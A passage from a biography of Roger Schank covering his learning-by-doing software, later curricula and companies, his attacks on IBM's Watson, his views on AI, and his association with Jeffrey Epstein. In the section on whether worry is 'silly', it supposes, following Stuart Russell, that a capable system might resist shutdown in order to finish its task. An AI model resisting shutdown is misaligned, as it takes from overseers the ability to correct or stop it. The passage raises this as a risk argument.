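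This is the indexing problem again, and ILS staff solved it by hand. They watched each clip, decided what its point was and labelled it in terms of the beginner's task and likely vocabulary. A medical student who forgot to ask a patient about a cough might then see a doctor describe making the same mistake and missing an allergy. TransAsk, a system for military officers learning to plan transport, took about a year and a half. The researchers filmed 33 experts and cut the material down to 21 hours of advice.

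Indexing is much easier in a simulation than in ordinary memory, because the designers know every mistake the program allows and can attach a story to each one in advance. At Yale, Schank had wanted to explain how an overcooked steak could remind a man of a haircut from thirty years earlier. The Sickle Cell Counselor did not have to make connections of that kind.

The videos also partly conflict with Schank's theory. In 1995 he wrote that people can't build up knowledge from other people's experiences, because the teller has already left out the details that a learner needs for labelling, and that the labels are highly idiosyncratic. Yet ILS gave every learner the same second-hand stories under labels chosen by its staff. The best defence is that a trainee who has just made a mistake has a fresh experience of his own to which he can attach the expert's story. This is plausible, but it needed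 testing.

ILS also tried to make new scenarios cheaper to build. Its GBS Builder led a designer through the Sickle Cell Counselor step by step and had the designer supply a counterpart to each part. In Bell and colleagues' example, a designer making a crime laboratory scenario to teach chemistry replaced blood samples with liver tissue and the genetic counsellor with a forensic scientist. They presented this as case-based reasoning, but the designer had to find the old case and decide how to adapt it himself.

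### Did people learn more?

Visitors seem to have liked the exhibit. Barry Aprison, the project director at the museum, told Garfinkel that visitors rarely stayed at an exhibit for more than a few seconds, but that people wanted to finish this one because they were curious about the outcome. An enthusiast on a mailing list, quoted by the computing education researcher Mark Guzdial in *Computers in school* (2001), said that the program held people for half an hour or more at the Exploratorium in San Francisco. That would be extraordinarily long for a museum exhibit, and the enthusiast gave no count.

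Bell and colleagues summarised three studies by the institute's own researchers. The first observed people using the program in the museum and found strong signs that it was engaging and usable. The second suggested that it taught facts about the disease effectively. The third came closest to testing Schank's theory, because it examined what the counselling task contributed. Bell and colleagues reported that the task helped people learn both the facts and when to apply them.

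Some evaluations had very few participants. Bell (1993), in *The role of anchored instruction in the design of a hypermedia science museum exhibit*, reported substantial gains in knowledge and confidence among adults at a community church, based on 21 tests beforehand and 10 afterwards. Those who took the later test may well have been the more interested ones. Some people probably learned something about sickle cell disease, but the result can't show that they learned more than they would have from a good talk of the same length.

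*Multimedia Simulation Cuts Training Costs for Andersen Consulting* (Smith and Hardaker, 1994) described a course on basic business practices whose interface ILS had helped to design. New consultants investigated the 14 departments of an imaginary company, interviewed its staff on video and presented their findings. The course took 38 to 45 hours, while the old one had taken 60 hours of private study and 40 in a classroom. Smith and Hardaker, who both worked for Andersen, put the savings at $10.5 million a year, which works out at roughly $3,500 for each of the just over 3,000 people who took the course annually.

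The shorter hours are a saving if the consultants learned as much, but Smith and Hardaker did not report how well either group did afterwards or how much the course cost to build. Another manager at Andersen, the institute's largest sponsor, told Garfinkel that employees who learn by doing "learn faster and retain more," but he offered no figures.

The best-known case against lightly guided teaching came later, in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), by the psychologists Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark. People can keep only a few new things in mind at once. They argued that a beginner who must discover a method while solving a problem uses that capacity to search for it and has little left for remembering what worked. They cited experiments in which beginners who studied worked examples learned more than those who tackled similar problems unaided.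 The advantage fades as people become more expert.

Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning* (2007). They said that Kirschner and his colleagues had lumped unguided discovery together with methods that give students a lot of help, such as hints, structured tasks and explanations when they need them. They also cited studies in which the guided methods had worked well.

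The reply largely applies to Schank's programs. Visitors to the museum had experts to consult and a short series of steps to follow, so they were far from being left alone with a problem. The criticism does count against his advice to start a job with no particular preparation. It also casts doubt on the Andersen course, which gave up to three levels of feedback on most activities but never showed the solution. New consultants, many of them fresh from college, might have learned more if they had seen the solutions.

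### "Where's the AI?"

Visitors to ILS kept asking Schank where the AI was in its programs. The question was reasonable, since the simulated customers couldn't understand speech or solve problems, and learners chose what to say with a mouse. In his 1991 article, Schank identified four things people meant by AI when they asked this.

Some people expected a magic bullet, a technique that would make a machine intelligent without anyone having to supply its knowledge. Business people expected an "inference engine", the part of an expert system that applies the rules. Schank thought this was fairly simple software that companies had promoted because investors wanted a product that could be sold many times. Others counted as AI anything they hadn't thought a machine could do, so they stopped counting chess programs once toy shops sold them. The fourth view, which Schank had proposed in 1983, was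 that AI means a machine that learns.

Schank's own answer was that the AI is "in the size". Researchers had been content with programs that handled a few examples and had left the rest to others, who never did it. He used his own work as evidence. FRUMP, the Yale program that skimmed news stories, covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on about 75 per cent of the stories on those subjects. The Defense Department wanted to use it, so he hired people to add knowledge, but after a year it was only slightly more reliable. His company Cognitive Systems later built a program to read messages about international bank transfers and named it ATRANS, after the primitive act. Banks used it, but building it took about thirty person-years, much of it spent on details such as the abbreviations of bank names.

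This account of the Yale programs was franker than their publications, and it explains why he now valued large collections of knowledge over clever prototypes. It is weaker as a defence of ILS. Schank said that a useful program contains AI if its designers used AI ideas about representing knowledge. But he also granted that one could build a video library that did not "know what it knows" and was "not wholly intelligent". The designers had used the ideas about memory, and the people using the programs did the learning.

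Eight years earlier, Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh had objected to Schank's habit of redefining the field. Bundy's *The Nature of AI* (1983) replied to "The Current State Of AI", in which Schank had made learning the test of AI. Bundy wrote that if AI programs had to learn because people do, they would also have to sing and dance. He proposed that mainstream AI was the study of computational techniques that might produce intelligent behaviour, and that using those techniques was applied research. On that view, the Sickle Cell Counselor was an application of work on memory. This seems the fairest description, and it doesn't make the program any less useful for teaching genetics.

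Schank's test of size was also awkward for his own approach. At Yale in 1974 he decided that a colleague's program for recognising the spoken numbers one to ten wasn't AI. It compared each sound with stored examples, and he didn't believe this could work for a whole vocabulary. He wanted a theory of how listeners use meaning to predict words. By 1991 he conceded that a machine might store all the words of English and compare speech with them. Speech recognition later succeeded mainly through statistics drawn from large collections of recordings, without the theory of understanding he had thought it needed.

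### Cognitive Arts

In 1994 Schank founded Learning Sciences Corporation, which became Cognitive Arts, to sell the kind of software that ILS made. Streaming Media's *Improved Learning* described him as the company's founder, chairman and chief technology officer. It also reported that he warned professors who were excited about putting their lectures online that a bad way of teaching would be no better on a screen.

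By August 2001, according to Guzdial, Schank had left Northwestern and just joined Carnegie Mellon. Andersen's ten-year commitment, made in 1989, had ended by then. Northwestern later absorbed ILS into its School of Education and Social Policy.

NIIT, an Indian computer education company, bought Cognitive Arts in February 2003. domain-b's *NIIT acquires custom knowledge solutions provider CognitiveArts* (2003) reported that NIIT wanted to enter the American corporate training market and did not disclose the price. According to Rediff, NIIT gained a consulting team of 40 and access to large customers in retail and financial services.

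## Later posts, companies and public statements on AI (2001–2023)

At Carnegie Mellon, Schank became a Distinguished Career Professor of computer science and chief education officer of the university's new Silicon Valley campus in Mountain View. He could now design whole degrees, after building exercises at ILS that lasted minutes or hours.

*What we know about learning* (2010) describes the kind of teaching Schank wanted to replace. A typical university course meets for three hours a week over fourteen weeks, or about 42 hours whatever the subject, and a student takes four or five courses at once. Schank thought this timetable, like the degree requirements he had fought at Yale, suited professors because it left them time for research. But most students wanted a job in the field, not a career studying it. Projects usually came last because they were expensive. One lecturer can address 500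 students, but a project course needs a teacher for every ten or twenty.

### The story-centered curriculum

Schank's alternative was the story-centered curriculum, which organises a degree as one long simulated job instead of separate subjects. He created the first master's program of this kind for the Mountain View campus in 2002.

Students work for a fictional organisation in teams of five or six. An email from an imaginary manager sets out a task, and a website supplies advice, warnings about common mistakes and suggested reading. The team divides up the work, submits the result to a mentor, and then either revises it in response to the mentor's comments or moves on to the next task. Some mentors are subject experts, and others are learning coaches, who help students plan their work and find out what they need to know. Each project builds on skills from earlier ones. Online students did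 the same work as those on campus, but met their teammates and mentors by web or phone.

Schank later used the method for an online MBA at La Salle, a university in Barcelona. The MBA was a series of simulated jobs, each at a different company. In the first project, a family-owned winery is short of cash and can't renew a bank loan. The students analyse its accounts, look for the causes of the trouble and prepare five-year projections for the bank. They learn to forecast cash flow because the winery needs a forecast, rather than because it is the next topic in an accounting course. In later projects they plan an online gift-basket shop, launch a social network for amateur performers and reorganise a supply chain.

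Human mentors also avoided the indexing problem, because a mentor can listen to a team and decide which of her experiences are relevant. But they made project teaching expensive again. Schank argued that it would be affordable online because teachers could be available on demand. That would save waiting and travel, but somebody would still have to read every team's business plan.

Schank's evidence for the Carnegie Mellon program was that it had run for more than eight years and that students were "clamoring to be admitted". But students might have wanted a Carnegie Mellon degree in Silicon Valley regardless of how the university taught it. Schank thought the right test of a program was whether its graduates could do the job. He said he had included that measure in his design but that the faculty "was not quite ready" for it, and he gave no results on graduates' job performance. The faculty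 also rejected his proposal to admit everyone who applied. A comparison with graduates of a conventional master's program would have been valuable, especially given the dispute over how much guidance beginners need.

At La Salle, Schank bypassed the faculty almost entirely. Ramón Ollé, a former chief executive of Epson Europe who was running the business school, thought its teaching was too theoretical. Schank offered to build any program Ollé wanted as long as the faculty did not have to approve it. In front of 25 faculty members, he interviewed "the president" about what people would need to be able to do for him to hire them, and the answers became the curriculum. This dealt with the professors' self-interest, but one employer's list is a narrow basis for a degree.

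### Trump University

From 2005 until about 2007, Schank was chief learning officer of Trump University, a company that sold business and property courses but gave no degrees. According to the Center for American Progress (2017), a liberal think tank, the company began with online courses and later moved into in-person seminars and mentoring. Schank's job fitted the online phase, since he had been designing such courses for years.

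His ideas also suited the company's marketing. At the launch, Trump told reporters that people were looking beyond a business education based on classroom hours and book learning, which was close to what Schank had been writing since the 1990s. Academe Blog's *More on Trump University* (2016) reproduced this remark from a Daily Beast article, whose reporters added that the company used its professors as a selling point from the start. Trump said in a promotional video that he had hand-picked the teachers. He later acknowledged under oath that he had not, as reported in The Intercept's *Donald Trump's Sworn Testimony About His University* (2016).

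Former students and New York's attorney general brought three lawsuits between 2010 and 2013. The attorney general accused Trump of defrauding more than 5,000 people. According to The Real Deal's *Trump calls AG "political hack" over university lawsuit* (2013), one of the central allegations was that the company advertised free workshops that were often sales pitches for a three-day seminar costing $1,495. Trump defended the school and said 98 per cent of students approved of it. He eventually agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $25 million to people who had attended between 2007 and 2010.

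Schank later suggested that financial hardship may have pushed Trump towards the more profitable seminars. The dates broadly support the distinction he drew, since most of Schank's term came before the period covered by the settlement, although the two overlap in 2007. The allegations also concern how the company sold seminars rather than how it designed its online courses. Still, the company advertised its professors and benefited from having a well-known one in charge of learning.

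### Socratic Arts, Engines for Education and XTOL

Schank founded Socratic Arts in 2002 and ran it for the rest of his life. It built training for companies and courses for schools and universities. In the undated profile *We don't need no education*, the journalist Mike Levy described a client who asked Schank for an online course in management accounting. The trainees were going to run burger concessions, so Schank asked whether they should learn to run a burger bar instead. He built a long simulation of the whole business, in which accounting came up when the trainees needed it. He also told Levy that he no longer thought e-learning was a good thing, because most of what companies bought was a book on a screen.

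The firm's government customers included the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Guard and the Defense Department, which paid for courses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity suits learning by doing unusually well because beginners can attack or defend a practice network without damaging a real one, and can usually see whether they succeeded. In *Our Founder, Roger Schank, Ph.D*, Socratic Arts said Schank was proudest of his government work but gave no figures for what the trainees learned.

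Engines for Education, a non-profit that Schank founded, applied the same approach to schools. He planned an online high school, the Virtual International Science and Technology Academy, in which students would spend each year on one curriculum. In the health sciences year, they would work in a fictional nutrition clinic, a sports medicine clinic and an organ bank. In February 2010 his team tested a one-week segment called Superworm, in which students had to redesign the earthworm to improve crop yields without killing the worm. Schank called the tests "a great success" and said that most students loved the work and the rest complained that it was easier to sit quietly and pass tests. He did not say how many students took part or what they knew afterwards.

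XTOL, short for Experiential Teaching Online, followed in 2012. Edge described it as a company that created learning-by-doing programs in any area of expertise for universities.

Schank wrote his main late books for teachers and parents. In *Teaching Minds* (2011), he proposed organising education around mental skills such as prediction, diagnosis and negotiation rather than academic subjects. *Make School Meaningful—And Fun!* continued his campaign against the standard school curriculum.

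### Watson and the charge of fraud

By 2014 AI was fashionable again, and Schank was one of its rudest critics. He accused IBM of fraud, denied that thinking machines were coming soon and ridiculed people who feared them. Some of these claims have held up better than others.

IBM's Watson program beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then used the name for a range of business products, which it advertised as "cognitive computing". In a 2015 commercial, Watson told Bob Dylan that it had read his lyrics and that their main themes were that time passes and love fades.

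Schank replied on his blog with *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015). He wrote that anyone who remembered the 1960s would call Dylan a protest singer, but that the songs seldom name the Vietnam War or civil rights, so a program that counted words would miss the protest. He also gave the example of someone saying that a friend has been buying a lot of sleeping pills. A listener worries about suicide, although nobody has used the word. Schank's group had tried to program the same kind of inference at Stanford and Yale.

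Schank accepted that Watson might be useful for analysing data. His charge of fraud concerned IBM's statement that systems like Watson "understand, reason and learn". He argued that reasoning requires goals, plans, past experience and some understanding of what other people believe. In a second post, published on Education Outrage in January 2016, he attacked line by line a commercial in which Watson offers a teacher the accumulated advice of other educators. Schank wrote that a good adviser would have first asked what her problem was.

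Watson's later history supports much of this criticism. IBM had promised that its customers could "outthink" cancer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project to advise on treatment, then shelved it in 2016 without using it on patients. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. In 2023 it revived the name as watsonx for products built on language models, a newer and different technology.

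That shows exaggeration, but fraud means knowingly deceiving people, and Schank offered no evidence of what IBM's managers believed. His own company, Cognitive Systems, had drawn a similar complaint in 1982. Schank's forecast at the end of the 2015 post, "AI winter is coming soon", was wrong, as investment in AI grew enormously over the next decade.

### "Machines cannot think"

In his essay *Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Schank declared the field dead and suggested renaming it "the attempt to get computers to do really cool stuff". He wrote that a robot just like a person would never appear and that nobody had really tried to build one. He had recently judged the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs designed to pass for human in conversation, and had needed perhaps thirty seconds to tell the programs from the people.

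He gave his reasons more fully in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015). Researchers could either copy how people think or use fast statistical computing, and the second approach had become dominant. He thought it produced machines that had no idea what they were doing. His example was a *Jeopardy!* clue about the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Watson answered "What is a leg?" and lost the point, because the oddity was that Eyser was missing one. Schank said that Watson knew the names of body parts but not what makes something odd. (He also said that Watson depended on Google, which was a mistake. It searched documents stored on its own machines and had no internet connection during the game.)

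Schank also proposed a test of ten questions that any person could answer easily and no computer could answer well. *Addressing the AI Hype*, an undated blog post, reprinted them with his comments. Five of them, slightly shortened, show what he was after:

| Question | What Schank thought an answer required |
|---|---|
| You invite a friend to dinner and he says he has just ordered pizza. What will he eat, and will he use a knife and fork? | Knowing that people eat what they order, and usually eat pizza with their hands |
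| I'm thinking of driving from Florida to New York next week. What do you think? | Working out why this person is asking: an old car, icy roads, somewhere to stay |
| My friend's son wants to drop out of school and learn car repair. What did I advise? | Knowing Schank's views on education |
| What would you first ask Bob Dylan? | Being curious about something |
| Does what I am writing make sense? | Comparing the argument with one's own beliefs |

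By late 2026, language models can easily answer the pizza question and infer Schank's advice about car repair from his published opinions. A good model, when asked about the drive, will mention the car and the weather or ask what the person is worried about. A good model can also find gaps in an argument. AI systems now work for hours on software and prove new theorems, so Schank was badly wrong about what statistical methods could achieve.

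Language models do much more than count words. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. To predict well, a model has to learn a lot about how events usually follow one another, including what happens after somebody orders a pizza. Schank's students had written that sort of knowledge into scripts by hand.

The Dylan question is different, because suggesting a good thing to ask him doesn't show that a model wants to know the answer. Schank thought wanting was central to intelligence, and in the 2014 essay he stressed that children have wants from early on. He also expected an intelligent machine to get smarter with every interaction. Current systems do this only partly, mostly by saving notes while the underlying model stays the same. Someone who considers curiosity or continual learning necessary for thinking can therefore still deny that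 these machines think, but can't use Schank's pizza question as evidence.

Schank was not always so pessimistic. In a September 2015 interview with Daniel Faggella, *The Call for a Storytelling Computer*, he said that an "intelligent teacher" able to hold a conversation and help a student in trouble was possible within 10 or 20 years, if somebody paid for it. This was a much better forecast. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years later, in November 2022, about two months before Schank died.

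### Was it "just plain silly" to worry?

In the 2015 essay, Schank also wrote that it was "just plain silly" to think people needed to worry about thinking machines, regulate them or grant them civil rights. His reasons were that the machines didn't understand anything and computers have no human needs. If anybody did build an intelligent robot, he argued, it would first be used as a household servant, and there would be no reason to give it the capacity to form a union.

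This is a fair answer to films in which robots resent their owners, but it doesn't address a more serious worry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others had already argued that the danger depends on a system's abilities and goals, not on whether it thinks or feels as people do. A chess program defends its king without being afraid of losing it. Similarly, a capable system with no desire to live might resist being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. People can also use such systems to do harm, whether or not the software understands what it is doing. Criminals already use AI to break into computers.

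Schank's own complaint about Watson also supports regulation. If a company sells hospitals a machine that gives advice about cancer without understanding it, patients have a good reason to want somebody to check the advice. A product doesn't have to think for governments to regulate it, as they do medicines and aircraft.

Schank's view of the machines of 2015 was better supported, since Watson was not about to take over. But he also wrote that there was "nothing we can produce" that should frighten anyone. He based that claim on how little the statistical approach could do, and that approach later did far more than he expected.

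### Language models and Schank's unfinished problem

In the same essay, Schank described a program he was still working on, which would tell a user the right story at the right time. His team had collected thousands of video stories about defence, medicine, drug research and other subjects, but staff still had to label each one by hand, as they had at ILS, a task Schank wrote that "only people can do".

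Kristian Hammond, Schank's former student and colleague at Northwestern, thinks language models could make Schank's ideas workable. Labelling stories is the obvious place to start. A model can describe the point of a transcript and easily produce many labels for the same story. Given the steak and the haircut from *Dynamic Memory*, it can identify what they have in common. Finding the haircut among thousands of stored experiences when nobody has suggested the comparison is harder, and this was always the difficult part of indexing.

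Researchers have begun to combine language models with case-based reasoning. Memento, an AI agent that Huichi Zhou and colleagues described in 2025, stores records of its successes and failures and retrieves similar cases to plan new tasks. This lets it improve without retraining the underlying model, which is close to what Schank asked for in 1983, a program that changes through experience. But Memento can use a case only because a language model, trained by the statistical methods he disliked, supplies the general knowledge.

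### Association with Jeffrey Epstein

In April 2002 Schank attended a symposium on common sense in AI in the US Virgin Islands. In *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, Minsky, Singh and Sloman thanked the financier Jeffrey Epstein for paying for the event. After a Florida court convicted Epstein in 2008 of sexual offences, one involving a minor, Schank continued to defend him in public. He told Slate in 2019 that he had never believed the allegations about under-age girls. Pollitt criticised the remark in *Jeffrey Epstein's Science of Sleaze* (2019). Files released by the US Justice Department in January 2026 contain Schank's name more than 1,500 times, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Late Northwestern professor maintained long-term relationship with Epstein, released government files show* (2026). Most of the correspondence dates from 2009 to 2017. The newspaper reported that Schank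 sent Epstein book chapters and blog posts, asked his advice about work and money, answered his questions about AI and put him in touch with at least three current Northwestern professors. It also reported that Schank disparaged women's intelligence in the emails and repeatedly used a racial slur for Black experts. A Northwestern spokesperson told the newspaper that the university was "aware of the documents involving this individual" and did not comment further.
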